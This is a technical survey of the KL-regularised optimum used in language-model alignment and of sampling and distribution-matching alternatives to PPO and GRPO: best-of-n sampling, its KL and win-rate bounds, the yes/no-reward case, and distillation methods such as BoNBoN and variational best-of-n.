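# Sampling and distribution-matching alternatives to policy-gradient training for aligning language models

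## What distribution is KL-regularised training aiming at?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each one from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Developers first train the model to predict a vast body of existing text, then align it, which means adjusting it so that its responses fit what people want. The best-known alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a separate model learns from their choices to score any response, and an algorithm adjusts the language model until its responses score well. That algorithm is usually a policy-gradient method, and the most familiar of these are PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation).

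Sampling and distribution-matching methods replace the last step. They use the fact that the objective PPO and GRPO try to maximise has a known optimum, which is a probability distribution with a one-line formula. Policy-gradient training is only one way to approach that distribution.

### The objective

For a prompt x, a language model assigns every possible response y a probability π(y|x), the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The letter π comes from reinforcement learning, where a rule for choosing actions is called a "policy"; here a whole response counts as one action. The reference model, π_ref, is the model before alignment. The reward r(x, y) is a number that scores response y to prompt x. It may come from a reward model trained to predict human preferences, or from a checker, such as a program that runs tests on code.

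Maximising the average reward and nothing else goes badly. A learned reward is only a stand-in for what people want, and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists what can come out when optimisation runs too far: repeated text, switches of language, mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and ends in a badly wrong answer. A perfect reward would not cure the problem. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the highest average reward belongs to a model that gives the single best response every time, and such a model has lost the variety of the original. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and they measure the move with the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

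KL(p || q) = Σ_y p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

The KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. The order of p and q matters because the first distribution supplies the weights in the sum. Suppose that p always gives response A, while q gives A or B with equal probability. Then KL(p || q) is log 2, about 0.69 nats, but KL(q || p) is infinite because q sometimes gives B and p never does.

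When a model is trained towards a target distribution, KL(model || target) is the reverse KL and KL(target || model) is the forward KL. The reverse KL is large when the model often gives responses that are improbable under the target, but it is fairly insensitive to good responses that the model leaves out. The forward KL is large when the model leaves out responses that the target contains, so minimising it spreads the model widely, sometimes over poor responses too. Both are zero only when the model matches the target exactly, so the choice between them matters only when the model cannot do so, which is true of nearly every model in practice.

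The objective for a prompt x is

J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π || π_ref)

where E_π is the average over responses drawn from π. The number β is a price: each nat of drift from the reference model costs β units of reward. A small β favours reward, and a large one keeps the model close to where it started. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, traces this objective to work on optimal control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which Ziegler and colleagues adapted to language models in 2019. Most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use a penalty of this kind, according to Lambert.

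### Deriving the best answer

Each prompt has its own optimum, so x can drop out of the notation for a moment. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for maximising something under a constraint. The constraint here is that the probabilities add up to one. Differentiating with respect to the probability of a single response, and setting the result to zero, gives

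r(y) − β [ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + 1 ] + λ = 0

where the multiplier λ is the same for every response. Solving for log π(y) gives

log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + constant

Taking exponentials, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities add up to one, yields the KL-regularised target:

target(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The normalising constant Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses.

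The target distribution reweights the reference model's probabilities according to reward. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model, the target favours the one with the higher reward by a factor of exp(difference in reward / β). With β = 0.1, a lead of 0.1 in reward gives a factor of about 2.7, and a lead of 1 gives a factor of about 22,000. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the target, because Z absorbs it. A response with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under the target, whatever its reward, and one with a tiny probability needs a very large reward to become common.

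A second argument, which *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses to prove that the optimum is unique, also measures how far every other model falls short. It begins with the logarithm of the target, rearranged to give the reward:

r(y) = β [ log target(y) − log π_ref(y) + log Z ]

Now put this expression into the objective. For each response the penalty contributes −β [ log π(y) − log π_ref(y) ], so the two terms in π_ref cancel. What remains is

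J(π) = β log Z − β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / target(y) ) = β [ log Z − KL(π || target) ]

The first term, β log Z, does not depend on π and is an upper bound on the objective. The objective falls below this bound by β times the reverse KL from the model to the target, so maximising the objective is the same as minimising that reverse KL. Dymetman adds that the equivalence still holds when π is restricted to a family of models, such as all the distributions that one neural network can represent. The best member of the family is then the one closest to the target in reverse KL, even if it is not very close.

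Even with the formula, the absolute probability of a response is almost never easy to compute, because it depends on the normalising constant Z. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) writes Z as the reference model's average of exp(r/β), which runs over every possible response. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 responses of a hundred tokens each. The relative probability of any two responses is easy to compute because Z cancels.

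The exponential form also depends on the direction of the KL penalty. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that if the penalty is KL(π_ref || π) instead, the optimal policy gives each response a probability of β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)), where λ is a constant larger than the highest reward. The identity above does not hold for this distribution.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues interpret the target as a Bayesian posterior. The reference model is the prior, which describes how plausible each response is before preferences are considered, and the factor exp(r/β) is the evidence. This interpretation is exact when rewards are never positive, because exp(r/β) then lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the probability that a response is acceptable. In their example, r is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1. The target is then the reference model conditioned on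 being inoffensive, and Z is the probability that a random sample from the reference model is inoffensive. Under this interpretation, maximising J is a case of variational inference, which approximates a posterior with the nearest member of a convenient family of distributions.

The practical benefit is that choosing which distribution the model should have becomes separate from choosing how to approximate it. Either step can fail on its own, since the target may express the wrong preferences or the approximation may be poor. The choice of target also doesn't determine the method. Variational inference and sampling are both standard ways to approximate a posterior, and Korbak and colleagues classify discarding bad samples as a form of sampling.

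They go further and doubt that reinforcement learning is the right frame for the problem. They argue that maximising reward without the KL term makes models degenerate, while some methods that minimise a divergence without being reinforcement learning work well, so the success comes from minimising the divergence. This is a good reason to think in terms of a target, but a weaker reason to choose any particular one, because a reward model's scores are not automatically log probabilities of being acceptable, and someone still has to pick β. The paper concedes that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on such settings. It also does not explain why reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model in the RLHF experiments that Bai and colleagues reported in 2022.

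### How PPO and GRPO pursue the objective

To increase the objective, a policy-gradient algorithm samples the current model's responses to a batch of prompts and scores each one with its reward minus β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), a term whose average is the KL penalty. It then subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the score of a typical response to that prompt, to get the advantage. The algorithm moves the network's parameters along the average of the advantage times ∇ log π(y|x), the direction that makes response y more probable, so responses that score above the baseline become more likely and those below it become less likely. Generating text takes a lot of compute, so PPO takes several steps on each batch (Lambert gives one to four as common practice). To avoid overshooting, it uses clipping, which stops a token from contributing to the update once its probability has moved by more than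 a set fraction in the direction indicated by its advantage. PPO also trains a value model, another network that starts as a copy of a language model and predicts the baseline at each token.

GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, saves memory by replacing PPO's value model with a baseline computed from a group of responses to the same prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and usually adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term. Lambert notes that when nearly all the responses in a group are right, or nearly all are wrong, the small standard deviation makes the advantages larger, so those prompts get more weight than they have in J. GRPO therefore optimises J only approximately. PPO and GRPO both learn only from responses sampled from the model being trained.

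### When the reward is yes or no

In mathematics and programming the reward is often a checker's verdict, 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The target then has a simple shape. It multiplies the probability of every correct response by exp(1/β), leaves the wrong ones alone, and rescales. If the reference model is correct with probability A, the target is correct with probability

A exp(1/β) / ( 1 − A + A exp(1/β) )

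As β shrinks towards zero, this share tends to one and the target tends to the filtered model, which is the reference model restricted to correct responses, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, proved this limit and argued that developers should aim at the filtered model explicitly. The filtered model is appealing because it is the closest to the reference model, in KL(· || π_ref), of all distributions that produce only correct responses. The divergence is −log A, which is 0.69 nats if the reference model is right half the time and 4.6 nats if it is right one time in a hundred.

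Dymetman, who co-wrote that paper, illustrates the idea with a prompt that has five possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first three responses are correct. The remaining values follow from the formulas above.

| | Reference model | Target, β = 0.5 | Target, β = 0.25 | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 (correct) | 0.10 | 0.176 | 0.196 | 0.20 |
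| Response 2 (correct) | 0.22 | 0.388 | 0.432 | 0.44 |
| Response 3 (correct) | 0.18 | 0.317 | 0.354 | 0.36 |
| Response 4 (wrong) | 0.25 | 0.060 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Response 5 (wrong) | 0.25 | 0.060 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Share correct | 50% | 88% | 98% | 100% |
| KL from reference model, in nats | 0 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

At every β, the second response stays 2.2 times as likely as the first, as in the reference model. The example also illustrates the identity for J. At β = 0.25, the ceiling β log Z is 0.831, and the filtered model scores 0.827. A model that always gives the second response is also correct every time, but it scores 0.621 because it has moved 1.51 nats from the reference model. Its reverse KL to the target is 0.84 nats, and multiplying this by β gives 0.21, the gap between its score and the ceiling.

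Setting β to zero has a different effect from making it very small. With no penalty, every distribution over the three correct responses scores 1, so the filtered model scores no higher than one that always repeats the same correct answer. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models switch the KL penalty off entirely. Their trained models may still give varied answers, but the objective does not reward variety.

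A small positive β protects variety less than the limit suggests. Dymetman compares two imperfect models on the same five responses. One is correct 93% of the time and keeps the correct responses in their original proportions; the other is correct 98% of the time but gives the third response 88% of the time. At β = 0.25 the more varied model scores higher, 0.820 against 0.674. Below about β = 0.06 the other model scores higher, because its five-point gain in accuracy outweighs the lost variety. Training that cannot reach the target may therefore drift towards repetition. However, *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) cautions that entropy lost through rising accuracy need not mean less variety among correct responses. Researchers also dispute whether this target is the right one.

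The two orders of KL also have different limits as β approaches zero. The forward KL, from the filtered model to the target, is 0.127 nats at β = 0.5 and 0.018 at β = 0.25, and it continues to fall towards zero. The reverse KL, from the target to the filtered model, is infinite at every positive β, because the target always gives some probability to wrong responses and the filtered model gives them none. The reverse KL is also infinite for any ordinary language model, which gives every string of tokens at least a little probability. Nobody can therefore train a model towards the filtered model by minimising the reverse KL directly, but this problem does not affect the forward KL.

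Two experiments with the same β but different reference models also have different target accuracies. For the target distribution to be correct 90% of the time, β has to be about 0.23 if the reference model is right on 10% of draws and about 0.45 if it is right on 50%. If the reference model is already right on 90%, no tilt is needed and β is infinite. Dymetman suggests specifying the desired accuracy instead of β, which requires estimating A first.

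Researchers often judge the result with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If each response to a prompt is correct with probability p, then pass@k for that prompt is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaged over many prompts, pass@k can distinguish models that have the same pass@1. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at every k, while a model that solves every problem on half its attempts scores 50% at k = 1 and 99.9% at k = 10. Kruszewski and colleagues therefore report pass@1 as a measure of precision and pass@256 as a measure of how much a model can still solve given many tries.

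### Other routes to the target

Gradient steps on the reward are optional because the target distribution is a reweighting of a reference model we can already sample from. The simplest alternative leaves the network unchanged and selects among its responses. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. Rejection sampling randomly accepts or discards each response, with a probability that depends on its reward, so that the accepted responses can follow the target distribution itself.

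A developer can fine-tune the network on the selected samples so that each later use needs one draw instead of many. Kruszewski and colleagues show that, with a yes/no reward and samples from the reference model, this fine-tuning minimises the forward KL to the filtered model. Distribution matching instead first specifies the target, then trains the network to fit it, measuring error by the forward KL, the reverse KL or something in between.

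Like PPO, these methods depend on coverage, the probability that the reference model gives to good responses. If the reference model produces a correct proof once in a million draws, the filtered model still gives that proof nonzero probability, but a batch of a thousand samples from the reference model will almost certainly miss it.

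## How close does best-of-n sampling come to that distribution?

Best-of-n sampling draws n independent responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. With n = 1 this is the reference model itself, and raising n shifts the output towards higher-reward responses, much as lowering β does in KL-regularised training. How closely the output distribution matches the KL-regularised target depends on how the rewards are distributed. For yes/no rewards the match is exact, even though the procedure doesn't use β, an exponential or a normalising constant.

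### The probability of each response

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the best-of-n distribution by placing all possible responses on a line from 0 to 1. The responses are in order of reward, worst first, and each occupies an interval as long as its probability under the reference model. A uniform random number between 0 and 1 therefore lands on each response with that probability. The interval for response y runs from F⁻(y), the probability that a random response from the reference model scores lower than y, to F(y), the probability that it scores no higher than y. F(y) is the quantile of y, so a response with F(y) = 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of the reference model's responses.

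Drawing n responses amounts to drawing n such numbers, and the winning response is the one under the largest number. The largest number is below t only when all n of them are, which happens with probability t^n. The probability that it lands on the stretch belonging to y is therefore

π_n(y|x) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

This assumes that no two responses have exactly the same reward, so ties need separate treatment.

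If a reward model now ranks the same five responses, with reference probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, in that order from best to worst, their quantiles are 1, 0.90, 0.68, 0.50 and 0.25. Raising these to the fourth power and subtracting from each result the next lower one, if any, gives best-of-4 probabilities of 0.344, 0.442, 0.151, 0.059 and 0.004. The worst response almost disappears, but response 2 is still more common than response 1 because the reference model produces it more than twice as often.

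Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it is under the reference model, because each of the n draws has only the original chance of producing that response. The KL-regularised target has no such limit. If the reference model produces a response with probability one in a million, best-of-64 returns it with probability at most 64 in a million, however high its reward.

### How far it moves from the reference model

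The cap on the multiplier means that the KL divergence from the reference model is at most log n. For years researchers quoted a sharper figure:

KL(π_n || π_ref) = log n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami and colleagues list papers from 2020 to 2024 that used the formula, starting with Stiennon and colleagues' work on summarisation. It is convenient because it depends only on n and requires no measurements. It follows from the line of responses if every stretch is so short that it is effectively a point. The largest of n uniform numbers has density n u^(n−1) at position u, while a single draw has density 1. The divergence is the average of log(n u^(n−1)) over the winning positions, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

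Each real response covers a range of numbers, so several of the n numbers can land on the same response. The identity of the winning response therefore carries less information than the exact position of the winning number, and merging outcomes cannot raise a KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound for every n and every prompt, and that it can be far above the true divergence. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs, with rewards 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns the bad output only when all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2^n, so as n grows it approaches a model that always gives the good output. That model's KL divergence from the reference model is log 2, or 0.69 nats, and the true divergence of best-of-n never exceeds this value. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and grows without limit.

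The formula's error depends on how often the same response is drawn more than once. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so it is nearly right when n²δ is far below 1. With n = 64 and δ = one in a million, the error is at most 0.008 nats. Long open-ended responses usually meet this condition, but short factual answers do not. In tests with Google's Gemma 9B, Beirami and colleagues found the formula inaccurate even at n of about 20 for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?". Their proposed estimator, which also uses the reference model's probability for the returned response, stayed close to the true divergence in their numerical examples.

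Because the formula can err only by overestimating KL, older plots of reward against KL may overstate how far best-of-n drifted, but they never make it look better than it is. The formula is still in use. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses it to measure optimisation pressure for n up to 8,192, where it gives about 8 nats.

Another common measure is the win rate, the chance that a method's response scores higher than a fresh response from the reference model, with ties counting as half a win. Comparing best-of-n with a fresh response takes n + 1 draws from the reference model, n for best-of-n and one for its opponent. Without ties, each draw is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1). Ties can only lower its win rate, and Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n + 1) is an upper bound. With the two equally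 likely outputs, the win rate never exceeds 75%.

| n | KL from the reference model, in nats (upper bound) | Win rate (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |

The five ranked responses come close to these bounds even though repeats are frequent. Best-of-4, for example, diverges from the reference model by 0.61 nats and wins 78.8% of the time. Returns diminish quickly. Going from 16 draws to 64 quadruples the sampling compute and adds 1.3 nats of divergence from the reference model, but raises the win rate by only about four points.

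### The reward that best-of-n optimises

When each response is improbable, F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n is approximately the length of the stretch, π_ref(y|x), times the slope of t^n at that point, n F(y)^(n−1). Writing the power as an exponential gives

π_n(y|x) ≈ n π_ref(y|x) exp( (n − 1) log F(y) )

This is a KL-regularised target with reward log F(y), the logarithm of the response's quantile, and β = 1/(n − 1). Its normalising constant is 1/n for every prompt. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, point out this equivalence and give an exact version for responses that are not improbable, which adds a correction of between 0 and (log n)/(n − 1) to the reward. They found that the correction mattered little in practice. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) derives the same reward by bounding the reverse KL from a trained model to the best-of-n distribution. Both papers use the result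 to train a model that imitates best-of-n in a single draw.

Best-of-n is therefore an exact or nearly exact solution to the usual objective, but with a different reward from the one that ranked the responses. This reward depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score, or applying any other increasing function, doesn't change it. The logarithm also gives most weight to the bottom of the ranking. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises the reward as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th, because both double the quantile. Sessa and colleagues conclude that best-of-n strongly discourages bad responses and does less to favor exceptional ones. They conjecture that this, together with its insensitivity to the scale of the scores, makes flaws in the reward harder to exploit.

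If repeated samples are rare, best-of-n moves the same distance from the reference model on every prompt, because the formula for that distance depends only on n. With a fixed β and the original reward, the target distribution moves further on prompts where the rewards vary more.

### Best-of-n is nearly optimal for win rate

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, asked which distribution has the highest win rate at a given KL divergence from the reference model. When there are no ties, a response's chance of beating a random response from the reference model equals its quantile, F(y), so the best distribution is the KL-regularised target with F(y) as the reward. Best-of-n uses log F(y) instead. Gui and colleagues calculate that its win rate is always within one percentage point of the highest possible at the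 same KL divergence, and that the gap is largest at n = 2. Their formulas give a maximum of 67.6% at the KL divergence of best-of-2, which wins 66.7% of the time. At the KL divergence of best-of-4, the maximum is 80.4%, and best-of-4 wins 80% of the time.

Gui and colleagues assume that rewards are continuous, which rules out ties and repeated responses. They consider this a mild assumption because the number of possible responses is so large. They also use the same reward to rank responses and to decide which one wins, so their argument does not establish that people would prefer the winning responses. Win rate counts a narrow win the same as a large one. They defend using it because pairwise preferences reveal the reward only up to an increasing transformation, but they accept that it is the wrong measure when rewards have a meaningful scale. They also have doubts about KL as a measure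 of unwanted change, since response length varied widely in their experiments in ways that the estimated KL did not reflect.

Two distributions can also have similar win rates but differ in other ways. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with three outputs, whose probabilities from worst to best are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.45 nats from this model and wins 71.7% of the time. The distribution with the highest win rate at the same KL divergence wins 72.4% of the time. However, best-of-4 produces the worst output less often than that distribution does (0.8% of the time compared with 4.1%), and it also produces the best output less often (34% compared with 41%).

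### Comparison with the target for the original reward

Developers usually write the KL-regularised objective with the reward model's own scores, not quantiles, so how closely best-of-n matches the target depends on how those scores are distributed. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, found the exact condition for the two distributions to coincide when there are no ties. The score must have a maximum, and the amount by which responses fall short of it must follow an exponential distribution. log F(y) is then a linear function of the score, so best-of-n equals the target for the original reward with β = s/(n − 1), where s is the average shortfall.

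Normally distributed scores don't meet this condition, but we can calculate how close best-of-n comes for them. Suppose the scores have standard deviation σ and repeats are negligible. Aouad and colleagues prove that, with normal rewards, a distribution K nats from the reference model can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). The KL-regularised target reaches this limit, because multiplying a normal curve by an exponential shifts it without changing its width. The largest of 16 normal draws averages 1.77σ above the mean. Best-of-16 is 1.84 nats from the reference model, where the limit is 1.92σ, so it achieves 92% of the possible gain. Best-of-4 achieves 91%.

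By the same calculation, the KL divergence from best-of-n to the nearest KL-regularised target is 0.11 nats for n = 4, 0.28 for n = 16 and about 0.4 for n = 64. The two distributions differ mainly in spread. The target keeps the original standard deviation σ, but best-of-16 scores have a standard deviation only a little over half of σ. Best-of-n therefore gives up some average reward for more consistent scores.

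In this setting, the β that best corresponds to a given n falls much more slowly than 1/(n − 1). *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives an approximate formula, under assumptions it calls strong, in which β is roughly σ/√(2 log n) for large n. Halving β therefore requires raising n to about its fourth power, for example from 10 to 10,000. Randomised variants such as soft best-of-n remove the remaining mismatch by choosing among the n responses with probabilities that depend on their scores. The expected reward of one variant, *ExpBoN* (2026), approaches that of the exact target exponentially fast as n grows.

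Aouad and colleagues also ran both methods with real reward models. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter language model, then either applied best-of-n or reweighted the pool exponentially to approximate the KL-regularised target. The reward models were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and a much larger reward model scored the results. The highest score rose with the number of comparisons, following the same kind of curve for both methods. With the smallest reward model, the curve explained 99.2% of the variation for best-of-n and 99.1% for reweighting. With the largest, it explained 97.2% and 97.0%. This is good evidence that the choice of method has little effect on how the highest score changes with the number of comparisons, but the experiment did not measure how often the two methods would give the same responses.

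### Yes/no rewards give an exact match

When a checker marks each response right or wrong, many responses tie, so the rule for breaking ties matters. Suppose best-of-n picks at random among the highest-scoring responses. If at least one of the n draws is correct, it returns a random correct draw, and otherwise it returns a random wrong one. The relative probabilities among correct responses, and among wrong ones, therefore stay as they were in the reference model. If the reference model is right with probability A, best-of-n is right with probability 1 − (1 − A)^n, which is the reference model's pass@n.

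The KL-regularised target for a yes/no reward also keeps the proportions within each group, so best-of-n is exactly on the family of KL-regularised targets, at the β for which

exp(1/β) = [ 1 − (1 − A)^n ] / [ A (1 − A)^(n−1) ]

In the five-response example with three correct answers, A is 0.5. Best-of-4 is right 93.75% of the time and the factor is 15, so β is about 0.37. The three correct responses have probabilities of 0.188, 0.413 and 0.338, and each wrong one has 0.031. The KL from the reference model is 0.46 nats, well below the 0.64 in the table.

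A fixed preference among correct responses would break this match. If ties were always resolved in the order response 1, response 2, response 3, best-of-4 would return response 1 with probability 0.344, as in the ranked example, instead of 0.188. Choosing the first correct response sampled preserves the match, because the sampling order is random.

The match holds for one prompt at a time, and the corresponding β depends on how hard the prompt is. For n = 4, β is about 0.64 when the reference model is right on 10% of draws, 0.37 when it is right on 50%, and 0.14 when it is right on 90%. Using the same n for every prompt therefore applies the weakest preference for correctness on the hardest prompts. On a prompt where the reference model is right 10% of the time, the target with β = 0.37 would be right 62.5% of the time. Best-of-4 is right only 34% of the time, and matching the target takes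 ten draws.

As n grows, best-of-n approaches the filtered model, but the number of draws it needs depends heavily on coverage. If the reference model is right on 1% of draws, best-of-n needs 230 draws to be right 90% of the time.

### What happens as responses get longer

Best-of-n often achieves as much reward as reinforcement learning at a given KL divergence. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) looked for a theoretical explanation in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, using a simplified model of text. Each response has m tokens, the language model draws every token independently from the same distribution, and a response's reward is the sum of fixed rewards for its tokens. They let the number of draws grow with length as n = exp(mδ), where δ is the allowed KL divergence per token. As m goes to infinity, the KL divergence from best-of-n to the KL-regularised target, divided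 by m, goes to zero.

Only the proportions of the different tokens affect the reward in this model. A set of proportions that is δ nats per token away from the reference model turns up about once in exp(mδ) responses, so best-of-n with about that many samples should include such a response but few that are further away. The winner therefore has roughly the highest-reward proportions within that distance, and these are also typical of the target. The two distributions still differ in detail, because tokens are independent under the target but not under best-of-n. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, with two tokens and two draws, a particular token appears in each position with probability 0.334. Independent draws would put it in both positions 11.2% of the time, but best-of-2 does so 7.8% of the time.

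Tokens in natural language depend on one another. In October 2026, Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the theorem to Markov sequences, in which each token depends on a fixed number of previous ones. The reward must still be a sum of terms that each depend on a short stretch of text. They note that penalties for repetition and some controls on style have this form.

A reward for a correct proof or a helpful answer usually doesn't, because one wrong step can spoil an otherwise good response. Real models also use far more context than a short window, and their responses vary widely in length. The theorem also allows the total divergence to keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than m.

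The number of draws required is an even larger obstacle. Moving 0.01 nats per token from the base model over a 1,000-token response would take about 22,000 draws, and moving 0.1 would take about 10^43. Best-of-64 moves at most 4.2 nats over the same response, or about 0.004 per token. At practical values of n, the theorems therefore give an intuition for why the two methods behave alike, but the calculations for particular reward distributions are a better guide to the remaining gap.

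Yang and colleagues also report small numerical tests that do not rely on long responses. With random distributions over more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence from best-of-n to the target stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats. The 0.01 figure must depend on how they generated the rewards, since normally distributed rewards leave a gap of 0.28 nats at n = 16 however many outputs there are. Rewards equal to the logarithms of uniform random numbers, for instance, satisfy Balasundaram and Rameshwar's exponential condition, so we would expect a gap near zero.

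### What best-of-n requires

Best-of-n needs only samples from the reference model and a way to rank them, which can be a reward model, a checker or a person. It does not need the model's weights, gradients or token probabilities, so it works with a model that a developer can reach only through a paid API. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) adds that when preferences change, a developer has to update only the reward model, not the language model. There is no optimiser to tune, and the only setting is n. The choice of n still matters, because a larger n can make responses worse when the reward is faulty.

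For each prompt, best-of-n sampling takes n times the computation of generating one response, plus the computation to score all n. A service that answers a million prompts with best-of-64 generates 64 million responses and discards 63 million. The draws can run in parallel, which limits the delay but not the amount of computation. PPO and GRPO require a lot of computation during training, but afterward each answer takes only one draw.

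Best-of-n also draws as many responses for an easy prompt as for a hard one. Beirami and colleagues compare it with a procedure that keeps drawing until a response reaches a set reward. If a quarter of responses reach that threshold, the procedure takes four draws on average and wins 87.5% of the time, compared with 80% for best-of-4. However, its divergence from the reference model is 1.39 nats, compared with 0.64 for best-of-4. Best-of-10 has about the same divergence, 1.40 nats, and wins 91% of the time, so best-of-n gives a higher win rate at the same divergence but needs more draws.

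## Can a model learn to give the best-of-n answer in one try?

Best-of-n generates n responses for every answer it returns. Distillation, which means training one model to imitate the output of another model or procedure, moves the extra sampling into training, so the trained model generates only one response per answer. For a summarisation experiment, Gui and colleagues drew eight responses to each of 14,764 prompts, or about 118,000 in total. Best-of-8 generates seven more responses per answer than a distilled model does, so distillation would save as many responses as it used in training after about 17,000 answers. Training also needs gradient steps, but a busy service would quickly save enough computation to offset those too.

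Fine-tuning the model on the winning samples is the obvious way to distil best-of-n, but Gui and colleagues got only marginal improvements from it. In 2024, researchers published four methods that are more elaborate (BoNBoN, variational best-of-n, BOND and WIND) and tested them on models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer.

### Learning from the best and worst samples

BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, uses the worst of the n samples as well as the best. Best-of-n multiplies a response's reference probability by about n F(y)^(n−1), where F(y) is the response's quantile. Compared with the reference model, it therefore favours the best sample over the worst by (n − 1)[log F(best) − log F(worst)] nats. The quantiles of n random draws behave like n uniform random numbers. The logarithm of the largest averages −1/n, and the logarithm of the smallest averages −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n).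 The average preference for the best sample is therefore

(n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

which is 18.15 nats for n = 8.

One part of the BoNBoN loss is the squared difference between this number and the trained model's preference for the best sample over the worst, again relative to the reference model. A model can reduce this part by making both samples less likely, as long as the worst one's probability falls further. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long responses, so they added a second part, ordinary fine-tuning on the best sample, which keeps that sample's probability high. All the samples come from the reference model before training starts, and the method uses no policy gradient.

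Best-of-n is the exact optimum of the fine-tuning part of the loss but only approximately the optimum of the squared loss, although Gui and colleagues state that it is the optimum of both. Best-of-n has the right preference on average, but the squared loss penalises it because its preference varies from pair to pair. The difference is small for n = 2, where the distribution that minimises the squared loss is the KL-regularised target with reward F(y) and β = 0.5. That distribution wins 65.7% of the time at 0.15 nats from the reference model, while best-of-2 wins 66.7% at 0.19 nats.

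The experiments used Pythia-2.8B, an open model from 2023, for dialogue and for summarising Reddit posts, with n = 8. An existing reward model both ranked the samples and judged the results. The baselines were DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model, and IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss. On dialogue, BoNBoN reached a win rate of about 85% against the reference model, close to the 88.9% that best-of-8 achieves in theory. DPO and IPO could reach similar win rates only with large side effects, such as nearly doubling the average response length. Gui and colleagues did not compare BoNBoN with PPO.

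### Minimising the reverse KL with PPO

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* minimises KL(π || π_n), the reverse KL from the trained model π to the best-of-n distribution π_n. When repeated samples are rare, π_n is the KL-regularised target for the reward log F(y) with β = 1/(n − 1), so the gradient of this divergence is

−(n − 1) E_π[ ∇ log π(y|x) ( log F(y) − (1/(n − 1)) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ) ]

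Sessa and colleagues derive this identity with the correction for repeats and point out that it is the usual policy gradient for KL-regularised training. Variational best-of-n therefore uses PPO as its optimiser, so only its target is new.

The new reward requires an estimate of the quantile. Variational best-of-n draws M responses to each training prompt from the reference model, scores them, and calculates the share that score below y. The sampling and scoring happen once, before training, and M does not depend on n, so imitating best-of-512 takes no more compute than imitating best-of-4. After the scoring, training took as long as ordinary PPO. With n = 10, even M = 32 gave competitive results, and drawing the samples took ten minutes on one GPU.

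The logarithm of an estimated share is biased downward, but the bias disappears as M grows. Across 5,000 prompts, a statistical test showed no difference between the quantiles estimated from 250 draws and from 600. However, the test measures the largest gap between two curves, so it can miss small errors at the bottom of the ranking, which the logarithm magnifies. With 250 draws, a response that beats 0.1% of others often gets the same estimate as one that beats 0.3%, although their true rewards differ by 1.1.

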